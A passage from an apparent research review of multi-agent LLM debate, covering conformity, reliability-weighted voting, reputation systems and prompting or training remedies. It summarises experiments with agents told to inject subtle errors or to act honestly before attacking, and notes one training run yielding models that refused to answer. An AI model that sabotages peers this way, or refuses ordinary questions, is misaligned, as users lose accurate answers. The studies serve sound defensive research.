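In a debate, distrust can change the answers before anyone votes. Suppose seven agents discuss a yes-or-no question, and six begin with the correct answer. Each of the seven has learned to give the opposite of what most of the others say, and to keep its own answer if the others are evenly split.

If all seven revise at once, each of the six correct agents sees five correct answers and one wrong one, and switches to the wrong answer. The seventh sees six correct answers and stays wrong. All seven are now wrong. Another round would make them all right, so the result depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

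If the agents revise one at a time, with the correct ones going first, the first two switch to the wrong answer. The third then sees three correct answers and three wrong ones and keeps its own, as do the next three. The group ends with four correct answers and three wrong ones, so the vote is correct.

Real models reverse their peers' answers only some of the time. GPT-4o kept 73.4% of its correct answers under the Doubt protocol, and Llama3-70B kept 30.1%. If seven agents all began with the correct answer and each independently kept it at these rates through one revision, a vote afterwards would be right about 91% of the time for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama3-70B. If the agents all changed their answers on the same questions, as copies of one model might, the figures would be 73% and 30%. A vote before the discussion would have been right every time, so voting protects a system from distrust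 between agents only if it happens before they discuss their answers.

Experiments with real debates also find that discussion can make answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that after the first exchanges, agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Kaesberg and colleagues had agents discuss for one to ten rounds before voting, and accuracy fell slightly as the rounds increased. These losses are more likely to come from agents giving in too easily to a wrong majority than from learned distrust, since neither experiment gave the agents peers with a bad record.

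### Weights that turn against a source

A system can also distrust a source when no agent in it does, by giving the source's vote less weight. On a yes-or-no question, if the sources make their mistakes independently, the weights that produce the fewest errors are the log-odds of each source's reliability *r*:

weight = log(r / (1 − r))

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, as did Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman in 1984. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) apply it to language models. Each weight is the logarithm of the factor that Bayes' rule gave for the accountant's colleagues, so the weights of independent sources can be added. The software adds the weights of the sources that answered yes, subtracts those of the sources that answered no, and chooses yes if the total is positive.

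| Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 1/7 | −1.79 |

A source with an estimated reliability below 50% has a negative weight, so its yes counts as a vote for no. Suppose six peers have each been wrong five times out of five, which gives each an estimated reliability of 1/7, and a seventh agent is right 80% of the time. If all seven correctly answer yes, the total is 1.39 − 6 × 1.79, or about −9.4, and the software still chooses no.

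This total is too extreme if the six peers copy one another or share the same mistakes. If the software counted them as one source, the total would be about −0.4, which means 40% confidence in yes, as in the accountant's calculation. The software would still choose no. If it replaced negative weights with zero, the seventh agent would decide alone and be right 80% of the time. A plain vote would have been right whenever the six peers were right.

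For questions with more than two possible answers, *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses the weight log(r × m / (1 − r)), where *r* is the source's reliability and *m* is one less than the number of different answers the group gives. The same source can therefore count for or against its own answer, depending on what the others say. A source with a reliability of 1/7 has a weight of −1.79 if the group gives two different answers and +0.15 if it gives eight.

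*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that equal weights are best when all the sources are equally reliable. Its example is a system that samples several answers from the same model. If one copy has been wrong five times and another with the same prompt has been right five times, the difference is probably luck. Weighting the copies by their records would then make the vote worse.

### How long a bad record lasts

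The reliability in these formulas has to be estimated from a source's record, and a source may improve after a bad start. The simplest rule counts all successes and failures equally, so after five errors a source needs five correct answers to return to an estimate of 50%. If the software multiplies all earlier evidence by a fraction such as 0.8 before adding each new result, the source needs only three. Both columns below start from a uniform prior.

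| Correct answers since the five errors | Estimate with a simple count | Estimate with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 19% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% |
| 2 | 33% | 47% |
| 3 | 40% | 56% |
| 4 | 45% | 62% |
| 5 | 50% | 67% |

The difference grows with the length of the record. After 50 errors, a simple count requires 50 correct answers, but the forgetting rule requires four.

Forgetting also discards useful evidence. The rule can hold at most five rounds' worth of evidence, so its estimates stay between 1/7 and 6/7, and it can't distinguish a source that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 99% of the time. Four errors in a row lower its estimate for even a source with a perfect record to below 50%.

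Neither a simple count nor the forgetting rule helps with a source's first correct answer after a run of errors, because both update their estimate of the source only after that answer. On yes-or-no questions with log-odds weights, the simple count would treat the first five correct answers as votes for the wrong side, and the forgetting rule would do the same with the first three. BenchForm tests only the first correct answer after the errors, so even a system that recovers quickly could do badly on it.

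Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth described another solution in 1998, for cases in which the best source changes over time. Their fixed-share method gives each source a share of the total weight. After each question, the software reduces the shares of the sources that were wrong and rescales all the shares so that they add up to 1. Every source then passes a fixed fraction α of its share to the others in equal parts. With *n* sources:

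new share = (1 − α) × share + α × (1 − share) / (n − 1)

Suppose there are two sources, an error halves a source's share before rescaling, and α is 0.05. Source A is wrong and source B right on 20 questions in a row. Without the sharing step, A would end up with a share of about one millionth. If A then became right and B wrong, A would need 20 questions to catch up. With the sharing step, A's share never falls below 5%, and in this case levels off at about 9.5%. After the switch, A's share rises to 21%, then 36%, then 52%, so it overtakes B after three questions.

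If A never improves, it still keeps its 9.5% share. If the software chose between the two answers at random, in proportion to their shares, it would give A's wrong answer on about one question in ten indefinitely. If it always followed the source with the larger share, A's share wouldn't affect the answer. A larger α speeds up recovery but leaves a bad source with a larger share. Herbster and Warmuth's analysis suggests setting α to roughly the fraction of questions on which the best source changes, which a designer seldom knows in advance. Because the shares are always positive, this method can discount a source's answer but can't treat it as evidence for a different one.

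### Systems that score agents by their past work

Few debate systems keep records between sessions, but the infrastructure for doing so is growing. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites ERC-8004, a draft standard with a registry where anyone can post and retrieve feedback on AI agents, and customer ratings of agents on AWS Marketplace. Such ratings could follow an agent from one system to the next.

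Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a score that starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. After each question, a judge model rates the team's answer with a reward between −1 and 1 and estimates how much each agent contributed to it. Then:

new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

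Because the update multiplies the old score, low scores recover slowly. If the learning rate times the contribution is 0.2, five team failures with a reward of −1 lower an agent's score from 0.5 to 0.16. The agent then needs seven full successes to return to 0.5, two more than with a simple count. The whole team also shares one reward. If a distrusted agent is right but the others overrule it and the team fails, the reward is negative, so the agent's score can't rise unless the judge rates its contribution as negative.

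The main experiments had two honest agents and three that the researchers had told to introduce subtle errors. Usually, a coordinator model read the answers together with the scores and wrote the final answer. With agents and a coordinator based on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 75.5% with scores and 65% without them. For a chain of Llama 3.2 3B agents, it was 43% with scores and 23% without. The scores evidently helped these coordinators, even though they were small models like those that hardly responded to a stated reliability in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

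The method depends heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 3B as the judge, the best GSM8K result fell by 54%. Even with the better judge, plain majority voting did better than credibility scores on GSM8K, although most of the agents were dishonest. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the judge's estimates. They also found that the dishonest agents sometimes moved to the correct answer during the discussion. A majority vote counts those answers in full, while credibility scores discount them because of the agents' past performance. Some of the gap may therefore come from rejecting distrusted agents that were right, but the experiment can't separate this from the judge's errors.

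MiniRep, a system by Zhang and colleagues, rates agents on both their past answers and their current one. It scores each answer without access to the correct one, by combining the answer's agreement with the others and the verdict of a small verifier model. It also keeps a running average of each agent's recent scores, which moves 30% of the way toward a new score that is below the average but only 8% of the way toward one that is above it. After one bad answer, an agent therefore needs nine answers of its usual quality to recover half of the loss.

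The system penalizes answers that look malicious more heavily. For the next three questions, two penalties multiply the agent's weight by 0.02 and by about 0.007. The quality of the current answer can raise that weight by a factor of at most 20, so an agent that has just triggered these penalties will have almost no influence, even if its next answer is excellent. The system keeps scoring the agent's answers, so the agent's record can still improve. After three acceptable answers in a row, each further one reduces the suspicion more quickly.

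Zhang and colleagues tested the system with ten agents, three of them malicious in the attacked runs, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. Each method combined the same stored answers without any debate. These are average accuracies, in per cent, on two of the datasets:

| Dataset and condition | Best other method | MiniRep |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, no attack | 59.25 (plain majority) | 66.75 |
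| MATH, attack | 54.37 (simple count) | 61.95 |
| HumanEval Pro, no attack | 79.50 (plain majority) | 77.75 |
| HumanEval Pro, attack | 77.92 (EigenTrust) | 78.15 |

Five of the other methods weight agents only by past quality. Without an attack, none of them did better than a plain majority vote on mathematics or programming. They were more useful on mathematics when some agents were malicious, where a simple count of past quality came second to MiniRep. That count starts from a uniform prior and uses each agent's estimated reliability as its weight. It penalizes past errors much less than log-odds weighting does. Six peers that have each been wrong five times get a weight of 1/7 each, so together they count as much as one peer that has been right five times.

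In two of the seven attacks, the malicious agents behave honestly on the first 30 tasks and attack afterwards. Much like the Trust protocol, these two attacks test whether a system can withdraw trust from a source that turns bad. None of the seven includes an agent that starts badly and then improves. The dishonest agents in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments also kept the same instructions throughout. A system could do well in all these tests and still reject an improved source for a long time.

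In *DRF* (2025), agents rate one another after each task, but a test on 30 programming tasks leaves little room for a reputation to fall and recover. *CortexDebate* (2025) estimates how much each agent would gain from debating each peer and uses these estimates to shape the discussion, which still ends in a majority vote. *UMAS* (2026) compares a peer's confidence in the previous round with that of the agent reading its answer, so a peer that has often been confidently wrong would still appear credible.

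### Distrust of another group

Agents may also discount peers that have never made a mistake, just because the prompt assigns them to another group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes experiments in which twelve open models saw seven peers give the same wrong answer. Each model read in its prompt whether the peers belonged to its own group. The groups were arbitrary (Blue and Green), AI systems and humans, or model families. For model families, the prompt gave each model's true family and described the outsiders as GPT models.

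Averaged over the three kinds of group, the models switched to the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when it came from peers in their own group, 7.6% when it came from outsiders, and 13.3% when it came from unlabeled peers. The arbitrary colours had the strongest effect, lowering the rate for outsiders to 4.2%. The rate was 6.9% for peers from another model family, but the models followed human peers about as often as unlabeled ones.

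Following outsiders less often was an advantage here because the outsiders were wrong. Testing whether models also reject correct answers from outsiders would require a correct outside majority, which these experiments did not include. The researchers did test the effect of adding one correct peer when the majority was wrong. When the majority came from the model's own group, adding a correct outsider raised the rate at which models adopted the wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. A correct peer from the model's own group made almost no difference.

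Designers often combine different model families, hoping they will make different mistakes. If models give less weight to every answer from another family, right or wrong, they will miss some of the corrections that the mixture was meant to provide. This is an inference from experiments with wrong majorities, and it applies only where the prompt identifies who wrote each answer. The effect may also be small in models that reason before answering. With step-by-step reasoning, the average differences between the two kinds of majority and unlabeled peers were no longer statistically significant, and the correct outsider no longer did harm.

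Labels that sounded like credentials had a larger effect. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time when the prompt called the peers safety-aligned and 6.2% of the time when it called them not safety-aligned, though the prompt gave no evidence for either label.

### Mistakes that all the models share

Models from different families can still make the same mistakes, and discussion may reinforce them. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) use a mathematical model of debate to prove that accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception. They also argue that adding models is unlikely to help, because models learn from similar data.

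Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, tested groups of small models that answered multiple-choice questions and then saw how many peers had chosen each option. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that started mostly correct ended with the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that started mostly wrong. Increasing the group from six to 24 agents made no difference. Groups of different models scored between 60% and 66%, below the 71% to 77% their best members scored alone. When a minority had the correct answer on the hard questions, the others outvoted it in 71% to 100% of cases.

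None of the agents in these experiments had a track record, so any connection with learned distrust is an inference. But shared mistakes could easily produce the kind of history that BenchForm's researchers had to invent. Six models with the same misconception might fail together on five related questions and then all answer an unrelated one correctly. A system that kept one score per model across all topics would distrust all six. If it also weighted answers by log-odds and treated the models' failures as independent, it could reject their unanimous correct answer.

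If a system scores its agents partly by how well they agree, shared mistakes could also give a bad record to the one model that doesn't make them. MiniRep reduces this risk when the agreeing agents are copies of one model, since three equally weighted copies together receive at most 1.11 times the weight of one. It has no such limit for different models that make the same mistakes. Its separate verifier might still mark the lone correct answer as correct, but only if the verifier doesn't make the same mistake.

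## Guarding against wrong peers without refusing right ones

Most remedies for bad group decisions make an agent harder to sway. They could also make it keep its own mistakes and reject correct answers from its peers, as a peer's bad record can.

### BenchForm's two prompts

Weng and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One replaces the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant" with a persona, a "thoughtful and independent thinker" who checks others' answers but stays "open to agreeing with others when their answers are correct". The other, called reflection, is a follow-up message that tells the model to re-evaluate the answer it has given, to be open to agreeing with others "only if their reasoning aligns with sound evidence", and to put its own judgment first. BenchForm's peers never give reasoning, so a model that followed this message literally would never defer to them.

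Both changes lowered CR-D. The persona reduced it from 26.6% to 15.8% for GPT-4o and from 40.4% to 22.6% for GLM-4-Plus. Reflection reduced it further, to 11.6% for GPT-4o and 16.2% for GLM-4-Plus, and cut Llama3-70B's from 69.9% to 35.2%. Llama3-70B's published figures are slightly inconsistent, because its independence rate of 68.5% after reflection is higher than the maximum of 64.8% implied by that CR-D. Reflection was less reliable against wrong peers with a good record. GPT-4o's losses under the Trust protocol fell from 37.9% to 11.0%, but Qwen2-72B's rose from 30.5% to 45.0% because it tended to drop its own answer and join the majority.

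CR-D covers only the questions a model got right alone, so a model can lower it either by trusting its peers or by ignoring them completely. Its answers to the other questions would show which it was doing, but Weng and colleagues don't report accuracy for the two prompts, so receptivity can't be calculated as it was earlier. With reflection, GPT-4o kept 88.4% of the 72.3% of questions it had right, or 63.9% of all questions. It might still be ignoring its peers on the questions it got wrong alone, but even then its accuracy would be higher than the 58.7% it scored under Doubt without reflection.

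One published figure measures receptivity, though for peers with no history. Under Correct Guidance, Llama3.1-405B corrected 29.0% of its wrong answers without the persona and 13.2% with it. Weng and colleagues count this as a reduction in conformity, although they acknowledge elsewhere that conforming to correct peers can be useful. The persona also lowered the model's CR-D from 43.2% to 34.9%. It therefore made the model better at keeping right answers but worse at accepting corrections.

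### Six methods and one line

Zafar Hussain and Kristoffer Nielbo measured both effects for six methods in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They tested 23 open-weight models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. Each model first answered alone. To test resistance, they showed the model each question it had answered correctly again, along with four peers who all gave the same wrong answer. To test receptivity, they did the same with questions it had answered incorrectly, but the four peers gave the correct answer. The peers had no track record and, in the tests of the six methods, gave no reasons.

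Without any remedy, average resistance was 74.9% on MMLU, 41.1% on GPQA and 17.8% on SimpleQA, while receptivity was 59.6%, 70.0% and 94.3%, respectively. The models relied on their peers most on SimpleQA, where they were least able to check the answers themselves.

Five of the methods require an immediate answer. Devil's advocate has one peer disagree with the others by giving a different wrong answer. Question distillation tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers. The persona and reflection methods are shortened versions of BenchForm's, and here reflection comes before the model answers. Hussain and Nielbo wrote the fifth, anchored reconsideration, to avoid favouring either side. The sixth method, reasoning first, lets the model reason in writing while it can see the peers' answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared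 with no remedy.

| Method | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity | SimpleQA resistance | SimpleQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Question distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 | +5.4 | −6.4 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 | +10.0 | −8.0 |
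| Anchored reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 | +5.1 | −5.6 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 | +5.9 | −7.3 |

None of the five immediate methods improved both resistance and receptivity. On a graph of the two, these methods and the condition without a remedy lie close to a straight downward line, which accounts for 80% to 90% of the variation, depending on the dataset. The slope is also downward within almost every model, so it isn't a result of averaging across models.

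A model that answers immediately can rely only on its own inclination and the peers' answer. An instruction can change how much weight each one gets, but the prompt looks the same whether the peers are right or wrong, so the change applies in both cases. If a model follows its peers whenever its confidence in its own answer falls below some threshold, lowering the threshold makes it keep more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. On MMLU, the models without a remedy kept 75% of their right answers and failed to adopt the correct answer on 40% of the questions they had missed. With reflection, they kept 83% of their right answers, but the failure rate on missed questions rose to 56%. To keep more right answers and also correct more wrong ones, a model needs confidence that separates the two more clearly.

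Under anchored reconsideration, the model should change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason why the others are right. Despite its purpose, the method reduced receptivity on MMLU about twice as much as it increased resistance. It still favours the model's own view, because the model needs a reason to change its answer but not to keep it.

Some models are hard to sway even without an instruction. Across the 23 models, those that were more accurate on MMLU tended to have higher resistance (a correlation of 0.67) and lower receptivity (−0.42). The number of active parameters was not clearly related to how often a model gave in to wrong peers.

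### When the trade is worthwhile

Whether reflection is worth its cost depends on how reliable the peers are. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time alone, and its peers always agree with one another and are right with probability *r*, independently of the model. With the MMLU figures, and if reflection changes nothing else, it raises accuracy when:

0.75 × (1 − r) × 7.9 > 0.25 × r × 15.3

The left side is the gain from keeping right answers when the peers are wrong, and the right side is the loss from refusing corrections. The two are equal when *r* is about 61%. Reflection raises accuracy when peers are less reliable than this but lowers it when they are more reliable, even though it makes the model more resistant.

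A designer could therefore use peers' track records to decide when to use reflection, adding it to the prompt for peers who are right half the time and leaving it out for peers who are right 80% of the time. This assumes that reflection has the same effect whatever the peers' record, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning first was the only method that raised both average resistance and average receptivity on MMLU, but the gains were not statistically significant. Hussain and Nielbo separated the 20 subjects whose answers a model can usually work out, such as mathematics, physics and formal logic, from the 37 that depend mainly on recall. In the subjects that can be worked out, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5%. In the recall subjects, it changed neither by much.

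They made this division after seeing the pattern, which weakens the evidence. A rater who didn't know the results classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so the criterion at least seems clear. The estimate for receptivity is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 19.2 points.

On GPQA and SimpleQA, reasoning made the models more resistant to wrong peers but less receptive to right ones, as the other methods did. Most SimpleQA questions can't be worked out by reasoning. Many GPQA questions can, but the models answered only 36.9% of them correctly on their own, and a faulty derivation is poor evidence against a peer's answer.

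A gain in receptivity may not mean that the models listened to their peers more. Hussain and Nielbo used the models' immediate answers to identify the questions they missed, and a model might solve some of these without peers once it had room to reason. They had no condition in which a model reasoned alone, so they couldn't test this. The distinction matters less when the peer is distrusted, because a model that reaches the correct answer itself, as with the paid checks in Chen's escape room, doesn't need to trust anyone.

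### Harmful and helpful changes

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, found a less favourable result for reasoning. They gave four models with seven to nine billion parameters 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven question sets, four of them from BIG-Bench Hard. Each model answered alone, then saw six named peers' answers without reasons, and answered again with its first answer still in the conversation.

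Qu and colleagues compared unanimous peers with a mixed group, in which three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. The models gave up 15.6% of their right answers with the mixed group and 62.9% when all six peers were wrong, a rise of 47.3 points. The models corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with the mixed group and 51.5% when all six peers were right, a rise of 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct.

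The choice of baseline exaggerates this contrast. In the mixed group, the correct answer has three votes and every other answer at most one, so the group already protects right answers and helps to correct wrong ones. That leaves more room for wrong peers to do harm and less for right peers to help. Without the baseline, the difference is 62.9% against 51.5%, and it varies widely between models:

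| Model | Right answers lost, six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected, six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.3% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% | 59.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B followed its peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. But on average, the models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiments corrected a larger share of their wrong answers when peers were right than they lost of their right answers when peers were wrong. On MMLU, they corrected about 60% and lost about 25%. The corrected share was also larger on GPQA and SimpleQA.

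Qu and colleagues note that the questions a model gets wrong on its own are probably harder, which may limit how much its peers can help. This is a good reason not to treat their two rates as a pure measure of gullibility, but it can't explain why the studies disagree, since Hussain and Nielbo divided their questions the same way. Hussain and Nielbo used larger models, different questions and four peers instead of six, and their prompts didn't show the model its first answer. Any of these differences could matter, and neither study isolates them.

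Labels also changed the models' answers without making them more accurate. Qu and colleagues gave some of the six peers titles such as "team leader" or "senior expert". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the models changed to the answer those peers endorsed more often, by about 30 points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong.

### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

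With step-by-step reasoning, Qu and colleagues' models lost fewer of their right answers to six wrong peers (36.5%, down from 63.9%). But six right peers also corrected fewer of the models' wrong answers (32.5%, down from 52.7%), and the models kept their original wrong answer nearly twice as often (50.3%, up from 27.4%). The 63.9% and 52.7% rates include prompts in which one peer had a title.

The timing of the reasoning may explain much of the difference from Hussain and Nielbo's result. Their models reasoned once, with the peers' answers already in the prompt. Qu and colleagues' models also reasoned before seeing any peers' answers, and that reasoning stayed in the conversation, so a model that had argued for a wrong answer could continue the same argument. Its error was probably also harder to correct, because it had remained after reasoning, while the errors in Hussain and Nielbo's study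 were made in immediate answers.

Hussain and Nielbo recommend that, where possible, an agent work out its own answer before seeing its peers' answers. They did not test this procedure, and it is closer to the one that made Qu and colleagues' models less open to correction. It could still help if agents solve enough questions in the first round of reasoning, but neither study shows that it makes agents both better at resisting wrong peers and more receptive to right ones.

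Qu and colleagues also tested reflection as an extra round after the models had seen their peers' answers. Losses to wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, but corrections by right peers also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%. Reflection was somewhat selective, because the models went back to their first answer after 47.9% of the harmful changes and 29.8% of the helpful ones.

Peers' explanations can persuade a model to change its answer without improving it, so they may not help the model tell good corrections from bad ones. Hao and colleagues examined 487 cases in which a model kept its answer when it saw only its peers' answers but switched to a peer's answer after reading their reasoning. Of these changes, 30% corrected a mistake, 34% introduced one and 36% replaced one wrong answer with another.

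### Training in both directions

Training has improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of right ones more clearly than prompting has. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to, then trained models to prefer the better ones. One version used only examples of resisting wrong arguments, and another used equal numbers of examples of resisting wrong arguments and accepting right ones.

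Before training, Llama-3.1-70B kept its right answer in 54.5% of the test cases and accepted a correct one in 61.5%. Training it only to resist reduced acceptance to 13.7% without improving resistance, which averaged 50.7% and varied widely between training runs. Some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. Balanced training raised resistance to 80.4% and acceptance to 68.7%.

After balanced training, the probabilities that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave to its current answer and to the proposed one were alone enough to predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. The training seems to have taught it to compare the two answers using knowledge it already had. This qualifies Hussain and Nielbo's argument that only new information can improve both measures, since a model may have useful information that an instruction doesn't lead it to use. The peers in these debates had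 no track record, unlike those in *Epistemic Context Learning*, where training taught models to profile their peers.

### What carries over to distrusted peers

Neither Hussain and Nielbo nor Qu and colleagues gave the peers a history. The trade-off between resistance and receptivity probably also applies to peers with a bad record, because an instruction to rely on oneself gives a model no information about whether those peers are right this time. The effect on accuracy may be quite different, though, because models respond differently to such peers to begin with. Without a history, most models follow their peers too readily, and an instruction to be independent moves them toward their own answers. Under Doubt, some models do the opposite of what their peers say, and the same instruction could move them back toward their own answers too.

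This would explain how reflection can lower both CR-D in BenchForm and receptivity in the other experiments. It would also make reflection an incomplete remedy for learned distrust, because a model that ignores its peers instead of contradicting them will keep more of its right answers but still miss the peers' corrections.

The effect sizes can't be carried over. Hussain and Nielbo show the model correct peers only on questions it got wrong alone, so their scores, unlike CR-D, can't measure whether a model abandons a right answer that its peers share. Higher receptivity also isn't always better once peers have a record, since it can be reasonable to refuse peers who are usually wrong.

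*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, an earlier paper on KAIROS by Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), is the existing study closest to a combined test. It tries both a persona and reflection but reports only accuracy, with mixed results. With peers present, reflection lowered Llama3.1-8B's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 47.3% to 40.7% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's on a set of mathematics problems from 39.0% to 55.3%. Breaking these results down by the peers' past agreement with the model would be a useful first step.

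A full experiment would start with questions that each model had answered the same way several times alone. The peers would have been right in 20%, 50% or 80% of ten earlier rounds, and would be right at the same rate on the current question. The record of those rounds would not attribute invented answers to the model. Each model would answer under four conditions (no remedy, the persona, reflection, and reasoning first) and would also reason without peers. The experimenter would measure resistance, receptivity, and how often models abandon right answers that their peers share.

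An instruction that only shifts weight toward the model's own answer should make the model less receptive to reliable and unreliable peers alike, whereas one that helps it use peers' track records should reduce receptivity mainly to the peers who are right 20% of the time. The experimenter should compare these changes in log-odds, because a model that already refuses most corrections from unreliable peers can show only a small drop in percentage points. The condition in which the model reasons alone would show how many of the apparent corrections it could have made without peers.
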